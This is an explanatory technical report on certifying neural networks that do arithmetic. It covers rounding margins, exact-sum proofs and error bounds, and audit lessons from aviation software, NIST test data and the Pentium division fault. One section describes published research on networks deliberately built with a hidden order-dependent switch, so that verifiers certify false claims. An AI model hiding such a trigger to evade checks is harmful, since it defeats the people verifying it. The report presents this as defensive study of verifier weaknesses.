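Lower precision can break a network that is provably correct in 32-bit arithmetic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' shortest-path network subtracts each distance from 4,096. For a first link of length 5, it must store 4,091, which float16 rounds to 4,092, so the distance comes out as 4. The network was wrong from the first link in both float16 and bfloat16. A similar network that measures distances in a maze is exact for about 1.4 million steps in 32-bit arithmetic. In a test corridor, it failed at step 684 in float16 and at step 88 in bfloat16, in each case when it first had to store a number that the format can't represent.

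### The margin rule

Rounding is harmless if it doesn't change which symbol has the highest logit. Suppose that moving to another machine changes no logit by more than t. If every margin is greater than 2t, no answer changes. The proof compares the correct symbol with any wrong one:

new correct logit ≥ old correct logit − t

new wrong logit ≤ old wrong logit + t

new lead ≥ old lead − 2t > 0

Mohsenvand proved this rule in Lean and extended it to whole calculations by induction over the steps. The logits may change differently at every step, as long as no change exceeds t.

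On the laptop that runs Sketchpad, in a web browser with 16-bit arithmetic, the smallest measured margin was 3.02 logits. No answer will change if every logit stays less than 1.51 from its measured value. On a server with 32-bit arithmetic, the smallest margin was 3.96, so testing only there would have overestimated the laptop's smallest margin by 0.94 logits.

Mohsenvand measured these margins one view at a time, but Sketchpad processes up to 32 views at once. So he placed every view in random batches of 2, 4 and 32 and compared the logits. The largest change was 1.09. Twice that is 2.18, which is less than 3.02, so the margin rule covers all the batches he tried. No margin changed by more than 0.64.

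Mohsenvand acknowledges that his result does not cover untested batches. There are about 10¹⁰⁵ ways to fill the other 31 places in a batch of 32, and he tried one of them for each view. The 2,446 views fit into 77 batches. If we treat these as independent, the 3/n bound still allows a wrong answer in up to about 4% of random batches. The true figure is probably far lower, since the smallest margin is nearly five times the largest change he saw in any margin. But batches in real use aren't random, because their views come from calculations that run side by side.

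Software can remove this uncertainty by always adding in the same order. *Stochastic CHAOS* describes custom GPU routines that give bit-for-bit identical outputs whatever the batch, though they have drawbacks. With such routines, checking each view once on a device would cover every batch on that device.

A large enough change in the logits can overturn even a large margin. Mohsenvand also stored the weights of an earlier version of his model with only 4 bits each, and some margins fell from +9.4 to −8.9, so the compressed model got those views wrong. Their original margins were three times as large as Sketchpad's smallest. A drop of 18.3 means that at least one logit moved by more than 9.

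### Networks that never round

The margin rule needs a value for t that holds for every machine and every order of addition, and measurements on a few machines can't provide one. For some networks, Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoid this problem by proving that no rounding takes place.

Suppose that all the weights and inputs of a unit are multiples of 1/4. Every product is then a multiple of 1/16, and so is every partial sum if the unit's constant is one too. We can count them all in steps of 1/16. A 32-bit number can represent any whole number of steps up to 2²⁴ exactly, so Theorem 1 in their paper requires

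|w₁x₁| + |w₂x₂| + … + |b| ≤ 2²⁴ steps

where the w's are the weights, the x's the inputs and b the constant. The left side adds up the sizes of all the terms, ignoring their signs, so no partial sum can be larger, whatever the order. Every partial sum is therefore exact.

The sum 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 fails this condition, because the sizes of its terms add up to more than 33 million. The sum 1,000,000 + 1 − 1,000,000 meets it and gives 1 in any order.

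If the condition holds for every unit and every input in the domain, and the steps are within the format's range, the 32-bit network computes exactly what the mathematical network does. Running it once on every input then proves it correct for every order of addition. Most of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' networks meet the condition easily. The largest total is 44,405 steps in the card-checksum network and about 1.3 million in the day-of-week network.

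Ordinary trained weights will rarely meet this condition, because few are short binary fractions. For example, the 32-bit number nearest to 0.01 is 5,368,709 ÷ 2²⁹. Counted in steps of 2⁻²⁹, this weight alone takes up almost a third of the limit, and multiplying it by an input of 4 exceeds the limit. Training changes weights by tiny amounts, which leaves most of them with equally long fractions. The outputs of one layer then have long fractions too, and multiplying them by the next layer's weights produces even longer ones. Transformers also use exponentials, which computers can only approximate.

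A developer could round trained weights to short fractions, but this creates a new network that might give different answers, so the tester would have to check it from scratch.

The theorem also assumes that the hardware does every multiplication and addition in at least 32-bit precision and rounds to the nearest value. Several common settings violate this:

- TF32, a GPU mode that shortens 32-bit numbers before multiplying them
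- autocast, which automatically switches parts of a calculation to a 16-bit format
- fast-math options that rearrange calculations and use lower precision
- Winograd and Fourier methods, which speed up the repeated sums in image networks by computing different intermediate values
- flush-to-zero, which replaces extremely small numbers with 0

### Bounding the rounding error

When a network does round, Bhattacharjee and colleagues calculate how far this can move its output. They go through the network one layer at a time. Let h be the exact values entering a layer and ε the largest error they may already have. After the layer, the error is at most

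new ε = |W| × ε + γ × (|W| × (|h| + ε) + |b|)

where |W| and |b| are the sizes of the layer's weights and constants. The first part is the error inherited from earlier layers, and the second is the rounding in this one. For a sum of n terms, γ is about n × 6 × 10⁻⁸. The calculation starts with ε = 0. If the exact output is further from the decision threshold than the final ε, the computed decision is the same in every order of addition.

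This works well for their network that reads Roman numerals, which fails the condition for exact sums because it has weights such as 0.01. Its total error is at most 0.0088 for every numeral from 1 to 3,999, far below the 0.5 limit for rounding to the right whole number.

The bound is much looser for the tax network, at $1.90, of which rounding accounts for up to $1.88. In one run, the error never exceeded $0.18 at any whole-dollar income. Most of the loss of precision comes from separating the two filing statuses, which the network does by subtracting 30 from certain values and adding 30 back for the status that applies. For the five invented tax schedules, the bounds range from $0.94 to $2.63, and only one of those networks is proved accurate to within a dollar for every order of addition.

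In deep networks, the bound can quickly become useless. If the absolute values of the weights entering each unit add up to 10, the part of the bound inherited from earlier layers grows tenfold per layer. A bound of one ten-millionth after the first layer becomes at least 100 after the tenth, far more than any realistic margin. The actual errors would usually be much smaller, because many of them cancel.

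### Verifiers that certify false claims

A verifier that ignores rounding can certify a false claim. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) studied a trained network that a complete verifier had certified as robust to small changes in certain inputs, and developed an efficient search for inputs that contradicted the verifier's results. They also built networks for which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results.

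Many verifiers guard against this by rounding the ends of every interval outward, so that the interval always contains the exact result. Szász and colleagues proved that the interval may still not contain the result a real machine computes. In the three-term sum, a verifier that subtracts first gets an interval containing only 1, the exact sum, but a machine that adds the 1 first gets 0.

Someone could use this difference to hide a switch in a network. A unit that computes the three-term sum outputs 1 on some machines and 0 on others, and large weights can make the final answer depend on that output. Szász and colleagues built networks that respond to the order or precision of the arithmetic, and these could mislead every verifier they tested. They know of no verification method that is sound when the order of operations varies unpredictably. As a possible alternative, they suggest fixed-point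 arithmetic, which can keep rounding errors within known limits. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' condition for exact sums also rules out this switch, because its terms are too large to meet the condition.

These networks were deliberately built as attacks. In an honestly trained adder, rounding will probably matter only where the margin is close to zero, but a claim about every input must hold in those cases too.

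Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network, including how it rounds. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tests eight general software verifiers on this task. Its benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, contains 912 C programs, from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each program comes with a property to check, which is true in 450 cases and false in 462.

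The function x ÷ (|x| + 1) is a common replacement for S-shaped functions that take more computation. In exact arithmetic, it never decreases as x increases, but in 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x ≈ 15.000003.

On average, the verifiers gave the right verdict for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%, so roughly one in five of their verdicts was wrong. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. For some of the networks, Manino and colleagues instead found the correct verdict by running the network on every possible input. These networks take a single number between −2 and 3, and that range contains only about 2.15 billion 32-bit values.

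Verifying GPU programs is also slow. In *Incremental Verification of Fixed-Point Implementations of Neural Networks*, Sena, Alves and colleagues (2020) verified GPU programs for small image-recognition networks, and verification took a median of about 46 hours.

### Random choice of symbols

Language models often pick each output symbol at random, with higher-scoring symbols more likely. A model can then write a wrong digit even if every margin is positive. If each digit has a probability q of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in an answer of L digits is

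1 − (1 − q)ᴸ

If a model gets each digit wrong 0.1% of the time and the errors are independent, about 63% of its 1,000-digit answers will contain at least one wrong digit. To get 99% of those answers completely right, it would need an error rate of about one in 100,000 per digit.

The margin determines how low q can be. When symbols are sampled at the standard setting, a wrong symbol m logits behind the correct one is exp(−m) times as likely to be chosen. At Sketchpad's smallest margin, 3.02, sampling would produce an error at least 4.6% of the time. Sketchpad avoids this by always taking the highest-scoring symbol, and its certificate is valid only for that rule.

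The commercial models in Mohsenvand's comparison used their default sampling settings and answered each problem once, so some of their answers, both correct and incorrect, might change on a second attempt.

### When to repeat the check

Whether a certificate survives a change to the system depends on how the tester obtained it:

| Change | Margins measured on one device | Exact sums proved by Theorem 1 |
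|---|---|---|
| New weights | Repeat the check | Repeat the check |
| Lower precision | Repeat the check | Repeat it with the new format's limit |
| New library or device | Repeat the check | Still valid if the arithmetic meets the theorem's conditions |
| New batch size | Still valid if the margin rule covers every possible batch | Still valid |

Sketchpad's certificate is a file that records every margin, the numerical precision, the library version and the device. It also contains a hash of each model file, a short code that changes if the file changes. The software that runs the model rejects the certificate if any hash doesn't match. The certificate does not list the GPU driver version, although *Stochastic CHAOS* names driver updates among the changes that can affect numerical results.

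Mohsenvand says that a new GPU requires the full check, but by default his software repeats only the tenth of the views with the lowest margins. This partial check should detect a small loss of accuracy that affects all views about equally, because the lowest margins would become negative first. It could miss a larger, less even change, like the one in the 4-bit version, where views with margins of 9.4 failed. Checking all 2,446 views on the laptop takes only three and a half minutes, so there is little reason to skip the rest.

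## How conventional calculation software is audited, and what carries over

Every method for verifying a network's arithmetic relies on some conventional arithmetic. An ordinary program supplies the right answers, lays out the digits or compares remainders, and a processor does the multiplications inside the network. Engineers audit these programs and processors too, and they have a big advantage because they can read the rule that the program or circuit follows.

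### Reviews, tests and code coverage

Aviation has some of the strictest rules for software. DO-178C, a standard published in 2011 by the industry body RTCA, sorts aircraft software into levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. Developers write down what the software must do. At the higher levels, they link each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it, and they review the code against the requirements. They derive the tests from the requirements rather than from the code, and then measure how much of the code the tests have run:

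| Level | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|
| C | Every statement |
| B | Also both outcomes of every decision |
| A | Also the separate effect of every condition within a decision |

For example, a program that counts the days between two dates needs the rule for leap years:

leap year = divisible by 4, and (not divisible by 100, or divisible by 400)

If this is a single line of code, testing 2024 alone covers the statement, and adding 2023 covers both outcomes. Level A takes four years:

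| Year | Divisible by 4 | By 100 | By 400 | Leap year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | no | no | no | no |
| 2024 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 1900 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 2000 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Only one condition changes from each row to the next, and the outcome changes with it, so the four tests show that each condition affects the outcome.

Passing these tests doesn't show that the leap-year rule is right. If a programmer typed 200 instead of 400, the program would still give the correct answer for all four years and the coverage would be complete, but it would treat 2200 as a leap year. A reviewer could spot the mistake by comparing the line with the specification, without testing any year.

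Code coverage is most useful for finding code that can't be traced to a requirement. If no test runs a line, then a test or a requirement is missing, or the line has no purpose. A hidden trigger in a network is a similar problem, but a network has no lines of code to count, and neuron coverage is a poor substitute.

### Reference data sets

A program can follow the right formula and still lose accuracy through rounding. To detect this in statistical software, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the Statistical Reference Datasets, a collection of problems with certified answers. NIST computed the answers to the linear problems with 500-digit arithmetic and lists them to 15 significant digits. Testers score a program by roughly how many digits it gets right:

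correct digits ≈ −log₁₀(|result − certified value| ÷ |certified value|)

McCullough and Wilson (1999) used these data sets in *On the Accuracy of Statistical Procedures in Microsoft Excel 97*. They judged Excel 97 inadequate and advised against using it for statistical analysis.

One weakness was the standard deviation, which measures how widely numbers are spread. For 10,000,000.1, 10,000,000.2 and 10,000,000.3, it is exactly 0.1. Excel used a textbook formula that starts with

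sum of the squares − (sum of the numbers)² ÷ 3

The correct result of this step is 0.02, but both terms are about 3 × 10¹⁴. At that size, neighbouring 64-bit floating-point numbers are 0.0625 apart, so a program using this format can get 0 or 0.0625 but nothing in between. The final answer is then 0 or about 0.18. In Excel 2003, Microsoft changed the formula to subtract the average from each number first.

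Ordinary data would seldom have revealed this fault, which is why NIST included some very difficult data sets. A shared set of difficult sums would be just as useful for testing learned arithmetic, but a network's training data could easily include the published test. This risk is smaller for spreadsheets, since nobody is likely to fit their formulas to NIST's answers.

### Testing every 32-bit input

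The exact values of functions such as the exponential and the sine usually have infinitely many digits, so a computer can at best return the nearest number its format can represent. This is called correct rounding. The floating-point standard, IEEE 754, requires it for addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots, but only recommends it for most other functions.

A 32-bit function of one number has about 4.28 billion possible inputs, so testers can try them all. Gladman, Innocente and colleagues (2025) did this for 13 software libraries in *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single, Double, Double Extended, and Quadruple Precision*, comparing every result with a high-precision calculation. They measured errors in units in the last place, where one unit is the gap between neighbouring numbers in the format. A correctly rounded result is off by at most half a unit.

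Every library with a square root function rounded its results correctly for every input. For the exponential function, the largest error ranged from 0.5 units in the LLVM library to 1.94 in Nvidia's CUDA library for graphics processors. In several libraries, some less common functions were off by millions of units. All the one-input functions in the LLVM library were correctly rounded, as were 30 in the GNU library that use code from CORE-MATH, a project that writes correctly rounded functions.

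These results are certificates in the same sense as a complete table of margins, with similar limits. AMD's hyperbolic tangent function was correctly rounded for every input in the usual rounding mode but gave a wrong result in another mode. The same library can also give different results on different hardware, because some libraries use different code for different processors and some instructions behave differently on Intel and AMD chips.

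Functions with two inputs have too many cases to test them all. Raising one 32-bit number to the power of another involves about 2⁶¹ pairs of positive numbers, even excluding those whose result is too large or too small for the format. Gladman and colleagues therefore searched for large errors by splitting the range in two, sampling about a million points in each half, and repeatedly splitting the parts with the largest errors. Like a search for low margins, this can find errors but can't rule them out, so the figures for these functions are only the largest errors known.

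For functions that are too large to enumerate, programmers need a proof. *Le projet CORE-MATH* (2022) describes a method in three stages:

1. Compute the function quickly with 10 to 15 more bits than the answer needs, and prove a bound on the error.
2. If the result is further than this bound from the nearest point where the rounding would change, round it. The answer must be correct.
3. Otherwise, compute the function again with more precision. A separate program finds the inputs that are hardest to round, which determines how much precision is enough.

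The second stage follows the same reasoning as the margin rule for networks.

RLIBM, a project at Rutgers University, comes even closer to learned arithmetic. Lim and Nagarakatte (2021) start from the correct 32-bit answer for each input and work out the interval of values that round to it. They approximate the function with polynomials, and each interval limits the coefficients. A program finds coefficients that fit a sample of the intervals, tests them on the other inputs, adds any failures to the sample and tries again. Mohsenvand trained Sketchpad in much the same way, by repeatedly adding the views with low margins. In both cases, a program fits the numbers to examples, and people can rely on the result because it has passed a test on every possible input.

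### The Pentium division fault

Division takes two inputs, so there are too many combinations to test them all. In 1994, a fault in the division circuit of Intel's Pentium processor showed that errors in conventional arithmetic can be rare and hard to notice. Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, traced the fault by examining the chip under a microscope.

The Pentium divides in base 4. At each step, it has a remainder p and a divisor d, chooses a digit q from −2 to 2, and computes

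next p = 4 × (p − q × d)

Because digits can be negative, a later digit can correct one that was slightly too high. The first choice therefore only has to be close, and the chip can look it up in a table of 2¹¹ = 2,048 entries, using seven bits of the remainder and four bits of the divisor.

The method works as long as p ÷ d stays between −8/3 and 8/3. If the ratio is 2.6, the digit must be 2, and the next ratio is 4 × (2.6 − 2) = 2.4. If the table returns 0 instead, the next ratio is 10.4, and no later digit can correct the error.

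Entries for ratios above 8/3 are never needed, and Intel filled them with 0. To save time, the chip adds up only the leading bits of the remainder before each lookup, so it may read the entry one row too low. To allow for this, the table's designers had to lower some boundaries between digits, but they didn't need to lower the upper boundary of the region for 2. Shirriff concludes that Intel lowered that one too, and so left 16 entries at 0 that should have been 2.

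In 1994, Intel reported five missing table entries and blamed a script that had failed to copy them. Shirriff found 16 missing entries, but only five of them can cause errors, so the two counts are compatible. He doubts Intel's explanation because the missing entries fit a mathematical mistake rather than a copying error. He suspects that the "script" was the program that generated the table.

Only five of the 2,048 entries were bad, and a division reaches one of them only after an unlucky pattern of carries occurs several times in a row. This happens in about one in 9 billion random divisions, so a tester would need about 27 billion of them for a 95% chance of seeing an error. Still, there are 2¹⁰⁴ pairs of 64-bit floating-point numbers, ignoring signs and powers of two, so about 2 × 10²¹ pairs gave wrong results. The errors were usually in the ninth or tenth digit, and in rare cases as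 early as the fourth.

Intel found the fault during its own testing in May 1994, about a year after the Pentium went on sale, and corrected the design without announcing it. That October, the mathematics professor Thomas Nicely noticed wrong results in his research on prime numbers. He traced them to divisions such as 1 ÷ 824,633,702,441, which came out wrong on three Pentium computers and right on older machines. Comparing results from different processor designs revealed an error that gave no other sign.

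Tim Coe, an engineer who had designed similar circuits, then worked out the cause without access to Intel's plans. He studied 23 failing divisions found by another engineer, Andreas Kaiser. A regular pattern in the divisors suggested that the chip worked in base 4, and the rarity of the errors suggested how it handled carries. Coe wrote a simulation that produced the same wrong answers and used it to identify the faulty entries.

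Once Coe and others knew the algorithm, they could prove which divisors were safe. A division can fail only if the divisor, written in binary, begins with one of these patterns followed by at least six ones:

1.0001, 1.0100, 1.0111, 1.1010, 1.1101

A risky divisor starts with one of 5 of the 16 possible beginnings and continues with six ones. One in 64 divisors with those beginnings continues that way, so about one divisor in 205 is risky. Nicely's divisor is just below 3 × 2³⁸, so it begins with 1.0111 followed by a long run of ones. The best-known failure, 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727, has a divisor of 3 × 2²⁰ − 1, which fits the same pattern. The correct answer is about 1.33382, and the faulty chips returned 1.33374.

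The analysis also led to a simple workaround. If the divisor is risky, a program can multiply both numbers by 15/16 before dividing. This leaves the quotient unchanged and moves the divisor out of all five patterns.

The main advantage of knowing the rule was that the analysis could prove more than 99% of divisors safe from this fault. An error-free run of random divisions gives only an upper bound on the error rate. The analysis also made testing more efficient, because a random division by a risky divisor fails about once in 44 million tries, compared with once in 9 billion across all divisors.

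Intel repaired the chip by filling every unused entry with 2, so the exact position of the upper boundary no longer mattered. The new table was also simpler, using 74 rows of circuitry instead of 112.

Intel estimated that the fault would give a typical user one error every 27,000 years, while IBM, which made a competing processor, estimated one every few days. The two estimates assumed different distributions of the numbers people divide. Shirriff mostly agrees with Intel and thinks IBM chose numbers likely to cause errors. In December 1994, Intel agreed to replace all the faulty chips, at a cost of $475 million.

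The Pentium's table has 2,048 entries, almost as many as the 2,446 views in Sketchpad's list. Checking every entry against the correct boundaries would have exposed the fault immediately. But even a complete check can miss errors if its specification is wrong. The table followed Intel's incorrect boundary exactly, so checking it against that boundary would have missed the fault.

### Machine-checked proofs

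Chip makers can prove that their arithmetic is correct instead of relying on tests alone. John Harrison at Intel did this with HOL Light, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. His paper *Formal Verification of IA-64 Division Algorithms* (2000) covers the Itanium processor, which does floating-point division by starting with a rough estimate and improving it through a short sequence of multiplications and additions. Harrison proved limits on the error after each step and showed that the final result is correctly rounded. For square roots, he used a general error bound to cover nearly all inputs and had the computer check the remaining difficult ones individually.

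David Russinoff at AMD used a different proof checker, ACL2. In 1998, he published a proof that the multiplication, division and square root algorithms of the company's K7 processor meet the IEEE standard. He later verified the processor's floating-point adder from the detailed description that engineers use to design the circuit, which a program translated into ACL2's language. Proofs often cover only the algorithm, so they miss errors in the circuit design that this one could catch.

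Harrison and Russinoff knew the algorithm in advance and could follow its structure, but researchers studying a trained network first have to recover its algorithm from the weights.

A proof about a design also applies to the physical chip only if the chip behaves as designed. Shirriff mentions some early Intel 386 processors that multiplied 32-bit numbers incorrectly only at certain temperatures, voltages and clock speeds. A proof of the logic would not have revealed this fault.

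### Comparing the two audits

The table compares an audit of conventional arithmetic with one of a network trained to answer whole problems.

| | Conventional code or circuit | Network trained on whole problems |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Exact, and linked to particular parts of the code | Equally exact, but with no link to particular weights |
| Meaning of coverage | The share of statements, decisions or conditions that the tests run | The share of chosen input classes that the tests include |
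| Locating a fault | Engineers trace a wrong answer to a line or a table entry | The cause may be spread over many weights |
| Effect of a repair on other inputs | Engineers can often work out which inputs use the changed part | Retraining can change the answer to any input |
| Repeatability | Integer results are the same everywhere; other functions can vary with the library or processor | Logits vary with the device, precision and batch size |
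| Retesting after a change | Tests of the changed part and everything that depends on it | All tests |

The strongest argument for conventional code is that people can inspect the rule it follows. Someone can read the few lines of a column adder, prove by induction that the code works for numbers of any length, and skip testing almost entirely. If a test fails, they can find the cause and determine which other inputs it affects.

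But people can read a rule without noticing what is wrong with it. Intel's engineers had full access to their own table and still missed the error in it. In a large program, reviewers may also miss how two correct-looking parts interact, and there may be far too many inputs to test them all.

A network that works in small steps can avoid most of the disadvantages in the right-hand column. If it has only a few thousand possible inputs, a tester can check it as completely as a lookup table, even though nobody can read its rule. The tester can trace any failure to a particular entry. Retraining may still change other entries, but checking them all again takes minutes. In one respect, this is easier than auditing the Pentium's table, which required mathematical analysis to work out which entries a division could reach and what they should contain.

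The code that arranges the steps still needs a conventional audit. Using a network instead of an ordinary lookup table makes sense only if the network can also do something the table cannot, such as hold a conversation.

### Calling a calculator

A language model can also leave all the arithmetic to a calculator, and conventional auditing methods then apply to the calculator. The calculator's specification must match the task. A calculator that uses 64-bit floating-point numbers returns 10,000,000,000,000,000 for 10,000,000,000,000,000 + 1, so exact sums of long integers require a program that keeps every digit.

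The model still has to turn the question into calculations and report the result. Suppose a customer buys three tickets at $14 each and pays a $9 booking fee. The model should ask for 3 × 14 = 42, then 42 + 9 = 51, and answer $51. The three sources of error that Mohsenvand identified for combined procedures, in his Theorem 4, apply here too:

- wrong table: the calculator is incorrect for an input that the task needs
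- wrong transcription: the model asks for the wrong calculation, such as 3 × 41
- wrong combination: the results are right, but the model reports the wrong one, such as $42

It follows that

P(wrong answer) ≤ P(wrong table) + P(wrong transcription) + P(wrong combination)

If any call's result differs from the intended one, then at the first such call all earlier results are right, so either the model transcribed the call incorrectly or the calculator got it wrong. If every call has the intended result, only the combination can be wrong. Verifying the calculator reduces the first term to zero but does not change the other two.

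Mohsenvand measured transcription errors with the conversational version of his model. When a reply needs exact arithmetic, the model writes a short program, which Sketchpad runs. On held-out problems whose wording followed new patterns, it wrote the right computation this often:

| Type of problem | Right computation |
|---|---|
| Expressions within ordinary text | 98.3% |
| Equations | 96.7% |
| Word problems | 92.8% |

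When the model sets up a problem incorrectly, the calculator gives the exact answer to a different problem, and checking the arithmetic won't reveal the mistake. A larger model would probably make fewer such mistakes, but a certificate for the calculator wouldn't cover the ones it still made.

The model also has to use the calculator when a problem calls for it. After this training, it did so in 98.9% of such cases. The original model did so in only 80.9%, even with four examples in its instructions. When a model doesn't use the calculator, no guarantee about the calculator applies to its answer.

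The training also lowered accuracy on school word problems. The conversational model solved 49.1% of 1,069 new problems, compared with 54.9% for the original. It did worse both on the 619 problems where it used Sketchpad (327 solved instead of 368) and on the 450 where it answered directly (198 instead of 219). Mohsenvand concludes that the training had weakened its multi-step reasoning and that Sketchpad was not the cause.

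For some problems, a program can check the final answer against the original question. Mohsenvand's algebra system substitutes whole-number and fractional solutions back into the equation. In one test, he inserted 200 wrong solutions, and the system rejected them all. When he corrupted one arithmetic result in each of 200 other runs, the system rejected the answers from 185 of them. In the remaining 15, the corruption had not changed the answer.

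These checks are incomplete. By default, the system checks an expansion such as (x + 2)² = x² + 4x + 4 only at x = 1, where both sides equal 9. The wrong expansion x² + 5x + 3 also equals 9 there, so it would pass. A stricter setting tries four values of x. At x = 2, the two sides are 16 and 17, which exposes the error. Checking solutions by substitution also doesn't show that the system has found all of them.

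Word problems have no such check, because the question exists only in ordinary language. The best safeguard may be to show the user the calculation as well as the answer. Someone who knows the price is $14 can spot the mistake more easily in 3 × 41 than in the total alone.

### What aviation guidance asks of learned components

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has written guidance on extending the conventional audit to learned components. Its 2024 concept paper covers systems that assist people or work with them. Engineers draw conventional development as a V that runs from requirements down to code and back up through testing. *CoDANN II* (2021), which EASA wrote with Daedalean, a company that develops systems with learned components, describes a W-shaped version that adds data management and training.

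The concept paper is not specific to arithmetic, but its main demands closely match the problems of verifying a learned adder. Developers should:

- define the operating conditions and their ranges, which corresponds to stating the input domain
- keep the training, validation and test data separate, and if they change the model after a failed test, consider whether they need a new test set
- test the model throughout its domain, including edge cases, and also on unexpected inputs and inputs designed to cause errors
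- cover all pairs of operating parameters when they evaluate the model's performance
- show that converting the model for its final hardware has not changed its important properties
- keep records of every version of the data, the model and the tools

Testing every combination of values for each pair of parameters would be too weak for addition. If we treat the 20 digits of two ten-digit numbers as the parameters, there are 190 pairs of digits with 100 combinations each. About 1,300 random sums have a 95% chance of covering all 19,000 combinations. But a carry that starts in one column and crosses six more depends on 14 digits, and 1,300 random sums would almost certainly not include such a carry.

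EASA acknowledges that the available evidence is limited. Theoretical bounds on a large network's performance on new data are often too loose to be useful without an unreasonable amount of training data. Formal proofs appear to be limited to local evaluations. GPUs also need separate guidance.

Some of these difficulties are less serious for arithmetic. EASA (2026) notes in a conference paper that it may be hard to describe a learned system's behaviour fully through requirements, as engineers do for conventional systems. Addition, however, has an exact specification, so checking every possible step of a small network gives stronger evidence for that part of the system than testing on representative data.

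The guidance is still developing. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. In June 2026, the agency released a draft of its next concept paper, which covers systems with greater autonomy. Comments on the draft were due by 12 August, according to EASA's announcement (2026).

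The conference paper also discusses AI tools that aviation organisations use. A tool may not need formal qualification if something else fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such a check, the tool should meet a standard that matches the risk. By this reasoning, a network that multiplies long numbers might not need qualification if a conventional program verified every product before anyone used it.
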